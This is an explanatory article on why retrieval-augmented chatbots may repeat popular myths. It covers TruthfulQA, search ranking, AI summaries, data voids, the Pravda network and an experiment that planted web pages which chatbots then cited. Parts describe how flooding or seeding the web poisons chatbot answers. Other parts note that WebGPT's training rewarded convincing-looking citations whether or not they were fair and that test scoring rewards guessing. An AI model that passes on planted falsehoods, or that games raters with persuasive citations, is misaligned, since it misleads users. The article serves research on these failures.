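# Retrieval augmentation on questions where web sources share a popular misconception

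## Why might looking something up fail to correct a popular myth?

Retrieval augmentation means searching for documents and adding them to a language model's input before the model answers. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the broad modern sense of retrieval augmentation, which covers any system that inserts search results into the prompt, usually without showing them to the user. Some models also learn when to search.

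A search can supply facts that a model's training text lacked, but it is less obviously useful against popular misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. Search results come from much the same web as the training text, so a myth widespread enough to have shaped the model may well appear in the results too.

### Two kinds of false answer

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high likelihood under the model's training text. The model makes the false statement because the text it learned from makes it. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, a claim that people also make in writing.

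A fabrication is a false statement that a model makes up because it lacks the fact, not one it repeats from a widespread source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Researchers often call both fabrications and repeated misconceptions "hallucinations", even though the difference matters here.

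Kalai and colleagues prove that fabrications would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their argument concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where knowing other people's dates doesn't help predict the next one. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once. A model that has had only its first round of training should then get at least about 20% of such facts wrong, provided its probabilities are well calibrated (roughly, that they match how often things turn out true). This is because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear. Experiments also show that models are more likely to fabricate something about concepts that are rarer in the training text, a finding that *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from the training text separately,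 as "garbage in, garbage out", and offer no theorem about them.

Better learning therefore reduces ordinary mistakes but increases imitative falsehoods, which a model learns from text that is wrong. As an example of an ordinary mistake, Lin and colleagues cite GPT-3 multiplying 1,241 by 123 and answering 14,812, when the product is 152,643. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, a 2021 paper on one of the first language models with a web browser, describe imitative falsehoods as ones that the training objective rewards even with unlimited data and computing power.

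Retrieval is better suited to correcting fabrications than popular myths. If a page gives Kalai's birthday, it is very probably right, since nobody has any reason to publish a wrong date such as 15 June. The model's wrong guesses are also spread over 364 dates, so a page is unlikely to confirm the one it made. With a myth, the wrong answer is the same each time, and thousands of people have published it. Agreement between two sources is normally evidence that they are right, but a model's stored answer and a web page may both come from the same repeated text, in which case their agreement is very weak evidence.

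Failure isn't certain, though, because the web also holds refutations of famous myths, and a search may well return one. Lin and colleagues anticipated the difficulty in 2021, when they thought retrieval could help with truthfulness if models avoided unreliable sources.

### How TruthfulQA made imitative falsehoods measurable

Earlier question-answering tests mostly overlooked this kind of error. Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to provoke it. The benchmark has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, and each question targets a false belief that some people hold. The researchers tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test beforehand. The set is therefore deliberately harder for GPT-3 than a fair sample of everyday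 questions would be.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, by roughly the standard of a scientific article, so "I have no comment" passes. Because a model could score perfectly on truthfulness by declining every question, as Evans, Lin and Hilton pointed out in a 2022 follow-up, the benchmark also records whether an answer is informative.

In the original results, the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human score was 94%, based on one participant who answered 250 of the questions with a suggested two minutes for each. Much of the model's score came from declining to answer. Nakano and colleagues found that with this prompt it had no comment on 49% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

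That participant had access to the internet. Lin and colleagues did not test the same person without it, so the effect of searching is unknown. Still, the score suggests that the web has usable answers to most of these questions, at least for a reader who can tell a good page from a bad one.

The more surprising result in 2021 was that larger models did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the smallest model was truthful on 44% of the questions and the largest on 27%. To test whether odd wording was the cause, the researchers changed one to three words in questions from the set, turning them into ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Larger models did better on these, which suggests that the beliefs behind the original questions caused the trouble, although Lin and colleagues grant that other weaknesses in handling meaning are harder to rule out.

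These scores are now out of date. In early 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* judged the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be probably close to human level, and the largest models no longer came last. It partly credits post-training, the second stage of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, often with human ratings of its answers. Multiple-choice scores need some care, however, because *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version. They found that models scored about the same on it as before, which suggests that the models had not been exploiting the flaw, but *Judging by the cover* reports that surface cues such as negation and length separate true answers from false ones in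 the new version as well.

Progress has also been uneven from subject to subject. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) first tested four models on 50 myths without retrieved documents (closed-book). The models endorsed between 8% and 24% of the myths, compared with human figures of 51% and 63%. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), however, found that models repeated myths about autism more often than people did, though they rejected well-documented biomedical myths. So a model may already believe the myth before it searches the web, or it may start with the right answer and risk losing it.

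### "Do we use only 10% of our brains?"

The running example will be the question of whether people use only a small part of their brain. They do not. Brain scans show activity in every region during any activity, and damage to almost any part of the brain causes some loss of ability. The belief still persists, and it comes first in Koopman and Zuccon's list of 50 myths. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* (Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 269 university teachers in Ecuador, 72.8% of whom agreed that people use only a small part of the brain. The respondents were volunteers, so the figure describes them and not the country's teachers in general. TruthfulQA includes a question about what percentage of the brain a human typically uses. GPT-J, an early open model, answered about 20%, which is a variant of the same myth.

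A search on this question could return three kinds of page.

Looking up the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains may turn up sources that assert it. One example is the foreword that the broadcaster Lowell Thomas wrote in 1936 for Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. It credits the psychologist William James with saying that the average man develops only ten percent of his latent mental ability. James had spoken more loosely, of people reaching a fraction of their potential. A modern equivalent would be a sales page for brain training that promises access to the idle 90%.

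A page that debunks a myth also states it, often near the top and in the words a believer would use. For example, a science magazine's article might put the claim that we use only 10% of our brains in its headline, describe where the idea came from, and then quote a neurologist who explains that virtually all of the brain is active almost all the time.

Other pages mention the myth only in passing. *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025), a university blog post about teachers and chatbots, gives "we only use 10% of our brain" in brackets as an example of a neuromyth, a misconception about the brain and learning. Readers learn from the label that the claim is false. But a review of *Lucy*, the 2014 film whose heroine gains powers as she passes 10%, might repeat the claim as part of the plot without saying whether it is true.

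### From question to citation

A myth can enter or survive at every step as a system gets from a question to an answer with sources. WebGPT, which gave true answers to 75% of TruthfulQA's questions, is a convenient example because Nakano and colleagues describe each action it could take. Today's systems differ in detail, but they have the same task.

The question itself may contain the myth. In 2025, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, paired a plain statement of the 10% myth with a question a teacher might type: since students use only 10% of their brains, which exercises would unlock the other 90%? This question has a false premise, an untrue assumption built into it. If a model responds by looking for exercises, its search is based on the myth from the start.

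Next, the model turns the question into a search query. WebGPT chose its own search terms and sent them to Microsoft's Bing. Searching for "unlock unused brain capacity" is likely to lead to people selling courses, while "ten percent brain myth" is likely to lead to people correcting the error. Nakano and colleagues warn that any biases in the underlying model will influence how it searches.

The search system then ranks what it has. Many research systems do without a commercial search engine and score each passage by its similarity to the query, using a rule that Nakano and colleagues write as

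p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query)).

Here "embed" converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives a large number for a close match. The rule doesn't consider whether the passage is true. The sentence "We only use 10% of our brains" is about as similar to the running question as a passage can be, while a paper on brain metabolism that would help settle the matter may share almost no words with it. Commercial engines do more than match text, and Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering with part of WebGPT's truthfulness. But even a good engine can only rank pages that exist, and some topics, known as data voids, have few or no reliable pages.

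The system selects passages from the top results. WebGPT opened a page, quoted an extract, and saved it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the extracts. The final stage received only the question and the extracts. So if an extract from a debunking page includes the headline and the history of the idea but ends before the neurologist refutes it, the model receives the myth without the refutation.

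The model combines the retrieved extracts with what it learned in training. Suppose it answers, without retrieval, that people use 10% of their brains. A page debunking the myth contains those exact words, so the model may match them to its own answer and treat the page as support, even when the extract includes the refutation a few lines below.

The model then has to write an answer, even when the retrieved passages are thin or contradict one another. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better policy. This is still true when the model can search. While a model guessing someone's birthday produces a random date, a model guessing about a popular myth will most likely repeat the myth.

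Finally, citations let a user check an answer, but they also make it look more trustworthy. Nakano and colleagues raised two concerns about WebGPT. Its answers seemed more authoritative partly because of their references, and its training rewarded references that human raters would find convincing, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly. A user who follows the link beside "we use only 10% of our brains" may find that the citation is accurate because the page makes the same false claim.

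## What do search engines return when the question is about a myth?

A search engine ranks pages mainly by how well they match the query, how many other sites link to them, how often people click on them and how recently they changed. These signals help it find pages on the right subject, but it has no list of true statements to check those pages against, so a false page can do well on every signal.

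### What the ranking signals measure

In *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam quote a Google spokesperson as saying that traditional search and the company's AI summaries both aim to "match content from the web to the words in your query". Google calls these summaries AI Overviews. A language model writes them, and they appear above the links.

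Links to a site work like votes for it, and AI Business' *Google Applies AI Model to Improve Search ‘Snippets’* describes them as a signal of the site's expertise and authority. But people link to pages for many reasons, so a list of astonishing brain facts may attract more links than a careful explanation of brain scans.

In *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, Ryen White, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that people's existing beliefs affect which results they choose. If a search engine learns its ranking from many such choices, those beliefs can skew the results. For example, a page on how to unlock the idle 90% of the brain may rank higher because people who believe the myth click on it.

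Favoring recent pages helps with news, but it helps less with the brain myth, where the evidence is decades old and a sales page from last week is newer than the neurologist's article.

Google also tries to favour publishers with expertise and a good reputation. That is closer to what a searcher needs, although a reputable publisher can still repeat a popular error.

### Searching in the myth's own words

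Word matching alone can produce something that looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford gives the example of searching for "health benefits of coriander". Word matching favours pages that use the same phrase, and someone who thinks coriander has no health benefits is less likely to have written such a page.

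Debunking pages contain the myth's words too, so they can compete. The trouble is that the denial earns them nothing. BM25, a standard formula for word matching, shows why. It gives each passage the score

score = Σ w · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b·L/A)).

The sum runs over the words in the query. For each word, w is larger if the word is rarer, and f is the number of times the word appears in the passage. L is the passage's length, A is the average passage length, and k and b are constants, often 0.9 and 0.4.

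Suppose the query is "we only use 10% of our brains", and a 60-word passage of average length contains each of those words once, in a sentence asserting the myth. A second passage is identical except that the sentence begins "It is a myth that", which makes the passage 65 words long. The second passage scores 1.6% lower, purely because it is longer. The word "myth" adds nothing to its score because the query doesn't contain it. If the searcher adds "myth" to the query, the second passage scores clearly higher because only it contains that word.

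Systems that compare meanings instead of words also have difficulty distinguishing passages that repeat a myth from passages that deny it, because a few words of denial do little to change what a passage is about. A system that processes the query and passage together could detect the difference. But if it ranks passages by relevance, it would still have no basis for ranking the denial higher, since both passages are relevant.

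A debunking page that ranks well may still mislead searchers, because the results page shows only an extract. *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here's how* (2025) describes a small survey by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, of how its own recent articles appeared in Google. In 10–15% of searches, the text under the link implied that Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion. Google took extracts from different parts of the page depending on how the searcher worded the claim. Full Fact has an interest in the matter and gives few details of its method.

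### Health questions and the lean towards "yes"

Many medical myths have the form "X cures Y", so search results that lean towards "yes" can support them. In one of White's studies, two physicians supplied the correct answers to yes-or-no questions about medical conditions. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* (Hashavit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that White found the results favoured "yes" whatever the correct answer was, and that the search result was wrong almost half of the time.

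To find out why search results favour medical treatments, White and Hassan (2014), in *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, compared a popular engine's results with authoritative medical sources. They used search logs, deep result lists and crowd workers' judgements of the captions and pages. The pages in the engine's index already favoured treatments, and particular ranking signals and query terms added to the skew. An engine that picked relevant pages from that index at random would still favour them. One likely reason for the skew in the index is that people who sell or believe in a remedy write about it, while few people write about a remedy that does nothing.

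Hashavit and colleagues then studied people using live search engines. Physicians rated 40 treatments using reviews from Cochrane, a charity that assesses the evidence from clinical trials. The researchers asked 117 people to find out whether the treatments worked, and paid a bonus for correct answers. Excluding five "don't know" replies, 47% of the answers were right, 34% overrated the treatment and 19% underrated it. Random guessing between yes, no and maybe would have been right about a third of the time.

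These figures reflect both the quality of the search results and the skill of the people reading them. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, was the most common source, supplying 31% of the answers. Answers from PubMed were also the least accurate and the most likely to overrate a treatment, so bad websites don't explain the errors. When the researchers collected PubMed papers on the same questions themselves, those papers also leaned towards positive findings. A true but narrower statement can also mislead readers. For example, the physicians' answer to whether melatonin treats dementia was no, but one participant relied on a Mayo Clinic passage suggesting that it might improve sleep in people with dementia.

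In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) and recorded the first five links, leaving out videos. Academic health systems and government services were more common among these links than among the sources of Google's AI summaries, which relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. The links also scored slightly higher on four of six measures of credibility.

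Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, rated the ordinary links less favourably. They ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025 and graded the 144 websites that appeared most often. Shops and social media, which they classed as low in credibility, supplied 35% of the ordinary results from these sites but 17% of the AI summaries' sources. The two teams may disagree partly because Hu and colleagues looked past the first five links. Neither team checked the linked pages for false claims, so their audits can't show whether the lean towards "yes" has gone.

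### Conspiracy theories and the choice of engine

Search results can depend as much on the engine as on the question. In *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021) compared Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex. They used automated browsers in Ohio, California and London to run six searches in March and May 2021: "flat earth", "new world order", "qanon", "9/11", "illuminati" and "george soros". Two people then read all 375 distinct pages that appeared on the first page of results and recorded whether each argued for a conspiracy theory, argued against it, mentioned it neutrally or did not mention it.

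Google returned almost no pages that promoted a conspiracy theory, except for a small share of the results for "new world order" at the two American locations in May. Yandex returned the most. On Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, between 25% and 50% of the results for "flat earth" and "illuminati" promoted the theory. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo draw partly on Bing, which may explain why the three engines gave similar results. For "9/11", the share on Yahoo was close to half in some runs.

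The engines had access to much the same web, so filtering probably explains the differences. Urman and colleagues attribute Google's results to its deliberate efforts to reduce misinformation, and note that its instructions for the people who rate its results explicitly cover conspiracy theories. Most of the pages promoting conspiracy theories came from social media and dedicated conspiracy sites, and a search engine can demote an entire site. An error that appears on ordinary, respectable websites would be harder to remove this way.

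Bing's results matter here because chatbots use them. WebGPT searched with Bing, and *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT and Copilot as tightly integrated with it. The 2025 and 2026 audits discussed here cover only Google, so they do not show whether Bing has improved since 2021.

### Snippets and AI summaries

For about a decade, Google has also put an answer above the links. This answer, called a featured snippet, is a passage that Google extracts from one web page and displays in a box, so one bad page can become the answer. In 2017, Search Engine Land described a snippet that contained the claim that Barack Obama was planning a coup, while an ABC News story debunking the rumour appeared further down the page.

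Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds* covers an investigation in which Google also extracted conflicting snippets from the same source, depending on how the searcher phrased the question. A balanced article contains sentences supporting both sides, and a system that looks for the closest match to the query will tend to pick the side that the query's wording suggests.

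The main change since the 2021 audit is the AI summary. One appeared for 84% of the queries that Hu and colleagues ran in 2025, while snippets appeared for 32.5%. One also appeared for 96.4% of the longer health questions that Agnoli and colleagues used in 2026. The summaries' sources differ from the top-ranked links. In the 2026 audit, summaries that cited sources cited 8.5 on average, but these included only 44.4% of the top five links. A search engine's ranked links are therefore no longer a reliable guide to which pages its language model takes as input.

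Hu and colleagues also tested whether a slanted question produces a slanted summary. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each question, such as whether infants can have juice, whether it is safe and whether it is unsafe. For the 118 questions where all three versions produced a summary, they found no statistically significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the summary. The result was borderline (p = 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 8% of the time), so a modest effect remains possible.

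Google filters out some summaries after generating them. Hu and colleagues found 157 of these in the code of the results pages, hidden from users. The hidden summaries were less relevant than the visible ones and often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content.

### How pages come to share an error

Search results can agree because their writers copied one another. In 2008, for example, an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name the student had made up as a joke. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them as evidence for it, which is known as circular citation. Someone who then searched for the name would have found Wikipedia and several newspapers in agreement, although they all relied on the student's edit.

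Older myths spread by similar copying, but more slowly. A writer who needs an interesting fact about the brain reads in a book or on a website that people use only 10% of it, and repeats the claim, often without a source. The next writer has one more place to find it.

Language models can speed this up. Garetto and colleagues built a mathematical model of how answers to a new question spread across the web, and it contains two loops. People post answers that they found through a search engine, and they post answers that a chatbot gave them. The search engine indexes both kinds of post and returns them to later users and chatbots. Each competing answer has a quality q, which stands for the merit that many independent experts with unlimited time would see in it, and the qualities add up to 1. When somebody might post an answer, the probability that a copy is really added is

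r = (q + C) / Σ(q + C),

where the sum covers all the competing answers and C measures carelessness. Take one bad answer with a quality of 0.1 and two good ones with 0.45 each. If C is 0, the probability for the bad answer is 10%. At C = 1 it rises to 27.5%, and as C grows it approaches one third, the same as for the good answers. Garetto and colleagues conclude that heavy use of generative AI can outpace human checking. Their model concerns new topics on which the web starts out empty, so it applies better to a fresh rumour than to the brain myth, which spread widely without any help from chatbots.

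### Google's check for agreement

In August 2022, Google announced that it had begun checking callouts, the few words in large type above a snippet, against other high-quality sources. An AI model checks whether the sources agree with the callout, even when they word the fact differently. Google's example was the callout "8 and ⅓ minutes" for the time sunlight takes to reach the Earth. With the same update, Google showed 40% fewer snippets on questions with a false premise, such as when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln.

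Checking for agreement works well against an isolated mistake, such as one page giving the wrong figure for sunlight when the others give the right one. It should also have caught the Obama snippet, since no reputable news organisation was reporting a coup. But according to the news site TechYes, Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, told reporters that the check "doesn't establish something is trustworthy, it just looks around the top results".

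When the top results share a myth, the check will confirm it. Restricting the comparison to high-quality pages helps only if those pages are right, and the PubMed results show that a reputable source can lean toward the wrong answer. People who write for reputable sources may also believe the myth. Most of the Ecuadorian university teachers surveyed by Pesantez Aviles and colleagues accepted the brain myth, and people like them write pages on university websites. Copying adds to the problem because the check counts pages that agree and has no obvious way to tell whether their answers are independent.

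Google's written policy requires that snippets on medical, scientific, historical and civic subjects not contradict well-established or expert consensus, which is a higher standard than agreement among pages. The policy covers only snippets, so a page that contradicts the consensus can still appear among the ordinary links.

### Famous myths attract refutations

Search results for the best-known myths have often been more accurate than the findings above suggest, because famous myths attract people who want to correct them. In the 2021 audit, every engine returned many pages arguing against a flat Earth, though some also returned many arguing for it. For "qanon", which journalists were covering heavily at the time, most results debunked the theory on every engine except Yandex.

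There is also indirect evidence about psychological myths. Koopman and Zuccon used BM25 to find the closest match to each of their 50 myths in a large collection of web passages, without filtering for reliability. When they gave that passage to four language models, three endorsed fewer myths than they had without it. Koopman and Zuccon did not record how many passages refuted the myth, but the result would be surprising if most had supported it.

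Search engines return refutations less reliably for other claims. In the 2021 audit, no engine returned a page arguing against 9/11 conspiracy theories. The results presented either the accepted account or a conspiracy theory. Urman and colleagues suggest this was due to a data void, meaning that there was little refuting material for the engines to find.

A myth's age also seems to matter. In January 2026, Kasianenko and colleagues compared Google's results on two conspiracy theories. One, the "chemtrails" belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying, dates from the 1990s, and Google demoted problematic pages about it after researchers complained in 2015. Earlier in the project, Bruns (2025) reported in *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* that searches for and against the theory returned similar and mostly authoritative links, with an occasional conspiracist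 page.

The second, newer theory holds that "15-minute cities", a planning idea for putting shops and services near homes, are a plot to control residents. For this theory, 12.5% of the AI summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The wording of the query also made a difference, as when the researchers searched for "15 minute city segregation" instead of "15-minute cities".

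## What happens when few reliable pages exist?

Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, use the term "data void" for searches where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term.

One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated entries from weather, property and directory sites. Hardly anyone searched for the name, so the engines had little click data to use in ranking pages. A single new website could easily have reached the first page, and Bing users go on to the second page in fewer than 3% of searches. Most data voids like this are harmless until something leads people to search for the term.

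### Five ways a void opens

Golebiewski and boyd (2019) later distinguished five types of void: breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

Breaking news can make many people search within minutes for a topic that has almost no pages about it. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small place in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. While news organisations were still gathering facts, political activists posted claims on Twitter and Reddit that linked the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement. These claims soon influenced the first page of search results. Newsweek then reported on the activists' efforts under a headline that began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) points out that search results cut off the end of the headline, which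 attributed the claim to far-right media. Reliable reporting eventually fills this type of void, but it can take a while. In June 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that six of 11 chatbots were repeating a false claim about Chinese military aid to Iran six days after it first appeared.

Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators invent and surround with their own material before anyone else uses them. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, conspiracy theorists coined "crisis actors" for survivors and bereaved parents, whom they accused of acting. In 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a CNN presenter asked a student about the theory so that the student could deny it. Many viewers searched for the unfamiliar phrase and first found conspiracy pages that had been online for years.

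People keep searching for outdated terms after writers have stopped using them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives "social justice" as an example. Activists and institutions once produced most of the material about it, but newer pages often come from opponents who write about "social justice warriors". Search engines that favour recent pages therefore tend to rank the opponents' pages higher.

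A concept is fragmented when it has two names that lead to separate sets of pages. In 2018, for example, during a scandal over sexual misconduct in the Catholic Church, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned different material with different political slants.

Problematic queries are disturbing or loaded questions that reputable writers have seldom addressed in those words. For example, searching for "did the Holocaust happen?" has returned pages by Holocaust deniers, presumably because historians usually write about how it happened and take for granted that it did.

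Nieman Lab quotes Golebiewski and boyd's view that search engines can handle outdated terms and problematic queries much more easily than new terms or breaking news. Deleting bad pages isn't enough in any of these cases, because new bad pages can easily replace them if nobody has written good ones.

### How a void differs from a famous myth

The brain myth is in some ways the opposite of a data void. Many pages refute it, so a search engine can improve its results by ranking those pages above the ones that repeat the myth. A data void has no refutations to rank higher. If the only five pages on a topic make the same false claim, that claim will come first however the pages are ranked.

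A model's training data probably includes both the brain myth and its refutation, which gives the model some basis for discounting a page that repeats the myth. For an obscure topic, the training data may include neither the misconception nor its refutation. The model could then repeat a retrieved page, whereas without retrieval it might have declined to answer or fabricated something.

Whether a search finds reliable pages depends on its wording as much as its subject, so even a search related to a famous myth can find few. Suppose a company sells a course, here called NeuroTen, that promises to unlock the supposedly idle 90% of the brain. Someone who searches for "does NeuroTen work" may find only the company's own pages, even though many articles online explain that the idle 90% doesn't exist.

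Golebiewski and boyd describe the case of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. He wrote that he had earlier searched Google for "black on white crime" and that the first website he found belonged to a white supremacist organisation. Few websites outside white supremacist circles used that phrase. News coverage of the murders added other material to the results, and white nationalists moved to a new phrase.

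### Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers

Golebiewski and boyd wrote about search engines, but a chatbot that searches the web may depend on the same pages. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material.

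The researchers wrote or borrowed 13 yes-or-no questions. Three asked about broad claims that major news organisations had debunked, five about narrow claims that matched particular Pravda stories, and the other five came from an earlier NewsGuard test. In April 2025 they put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

Of these answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support the claim. Of the other 30, 19 either called the claim unverified or associated it with disinformation, and ten said that reports conflicted. Just one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

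The citations were concentrated on narrow questions, as expected if data voids were responsible. No chatbot cited Pravda when the researchers asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim journalists have covered widely. When they asked the same question about Armenia, Copilot cited Pravda all eight times.

The 34 citations are limited evidence because they came from only five questions, which the researchers asked repeatedly, and Copilot produced 28 of them. They also don't account for most of the false answers, since Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim and never cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out fabrication, although they think different chatbots would be unlikely to make up the same falsehood.

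### The dispute with NewsGuard

In March 2025, NewsGuard had reported a much higher figure, finding that ten leading chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of their answers. It attributed this to "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models absorb them in training or find them through search.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its rules for classifying answers, used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's report, disputes the last point in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), where she maintains that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. Outsiders would need to see the answers to settle this. NewsGuard also has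 a commercial interest, since it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims.

NewsGuard's analysts pose as users, such as a voter or a concerned parent, and look for weaknesses, so their figure measures how often chatbots fail on questions chosen to be difficult. Alyukov and colleagues instead kept the form of the question fixed, which let them compare broad claims with narrow ones. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users receive false answers, because neither set of questions is a sample of what people ask.

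The rules for classifying answers can also greatly change the result. Euronews (2026) describes a test of five models on claims from R-FBI, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of their answers. In 16.6% they endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9% they discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. The failure rate is nearly half if that last group counts as failures, and about a sixth if it doesn't.

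The two sides mostly agree on the role of data voids. Sadeghi reports that chatbots do well on events that the press has covered thoroughly. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all but one correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. They did worse with Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who supposedly died in a Russian strike in January 2025. No such pilot existed. Before the story appeared, the only Jepp Hansen on the web was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so searches for the name led to the false story, which several chatbots repeated.

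They disagree about whether anyone is deliberately exploiting the voids. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign to do so would concentrate on neglected topics, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. But a network that publishes so widely will also cover some neglected topics, so a void can explain how a false page gets into an answer, whatever its publisher intended. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported finding Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Pravda's claims could therefore reach models through training as well as search, though their presence in the archive doesn't show that they have changed any answers.

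Blocking Pravda's sites would help only partly. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots still repeated the claims but cited other unreliable Russian sources instead of Pravda.

A topic can have many reliable pages in one language and few or none in another. Sadeghi describes tests by The Times and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic and several Nordic languages. But chatbots can also search across languages more easily than most people can. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield recalls conspiracy theories that had been refuted only in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarised the refutation.

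### An experiment with artificial voids

Alyukov and colleagues had to infer where the voids were, but Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, created their own. They devised 56 harmless claims and terms, covering all five types of void, and published one web page about each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

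The chatbot used content from the pages, or linked to them, in 156 answers (31%). It did both in 144 of these, used the content without a link in five, and linked to a page without using its content in seven.

The 31% is an average over conditions that the researchers chose, including 15 pages that they left for search engines to discover unaided. None of those pages ever surfaced, and without them the figure is 42.3%. Among the types of void, pages surfaced most often for questions about recent events and least often for questions that assumed a conspiracy. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may make chatbots more cautious, but they did not test this.

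An answer counted towards the 31% even if the chatbot cited the page but added that no other source confirmed it. Guerra and colleagues therefore examined the 149 answers that had cited or used the content, and found a warning or some expression of doubt in 26.8% of them. The other 109 answers, about 22% of all 504, passed on the content without any visible doubt.

Some of those 109 answers may have been reasonable. One of the invented terms was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", for places where sensors and automated decision systems are switched off. If only one page on the web defines the term, a chatbot asked what it means can sensibly report that definition, though it should mention that it found nothing else. But explaining why the aircraft in Singapore were all red would be a plain error. The experiment did not separate the two kinds of answer.

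Choosing a different chatbot or changing the tone of the question had no large effect on whether a page surfaced in the answer, although smaller effects are possible. Sceptical questions did produce more warnings. Of the answers that cited or used the content, 41% contained a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral.

Guerra and colleagues did not run the same test on well-covered topics, so they can't say how much of the 31% was due to the voids. They point out that a fair comparison would be hard because topics differ in other ways, and that planting false claims about a subject like vaccines would raise ethical problems.

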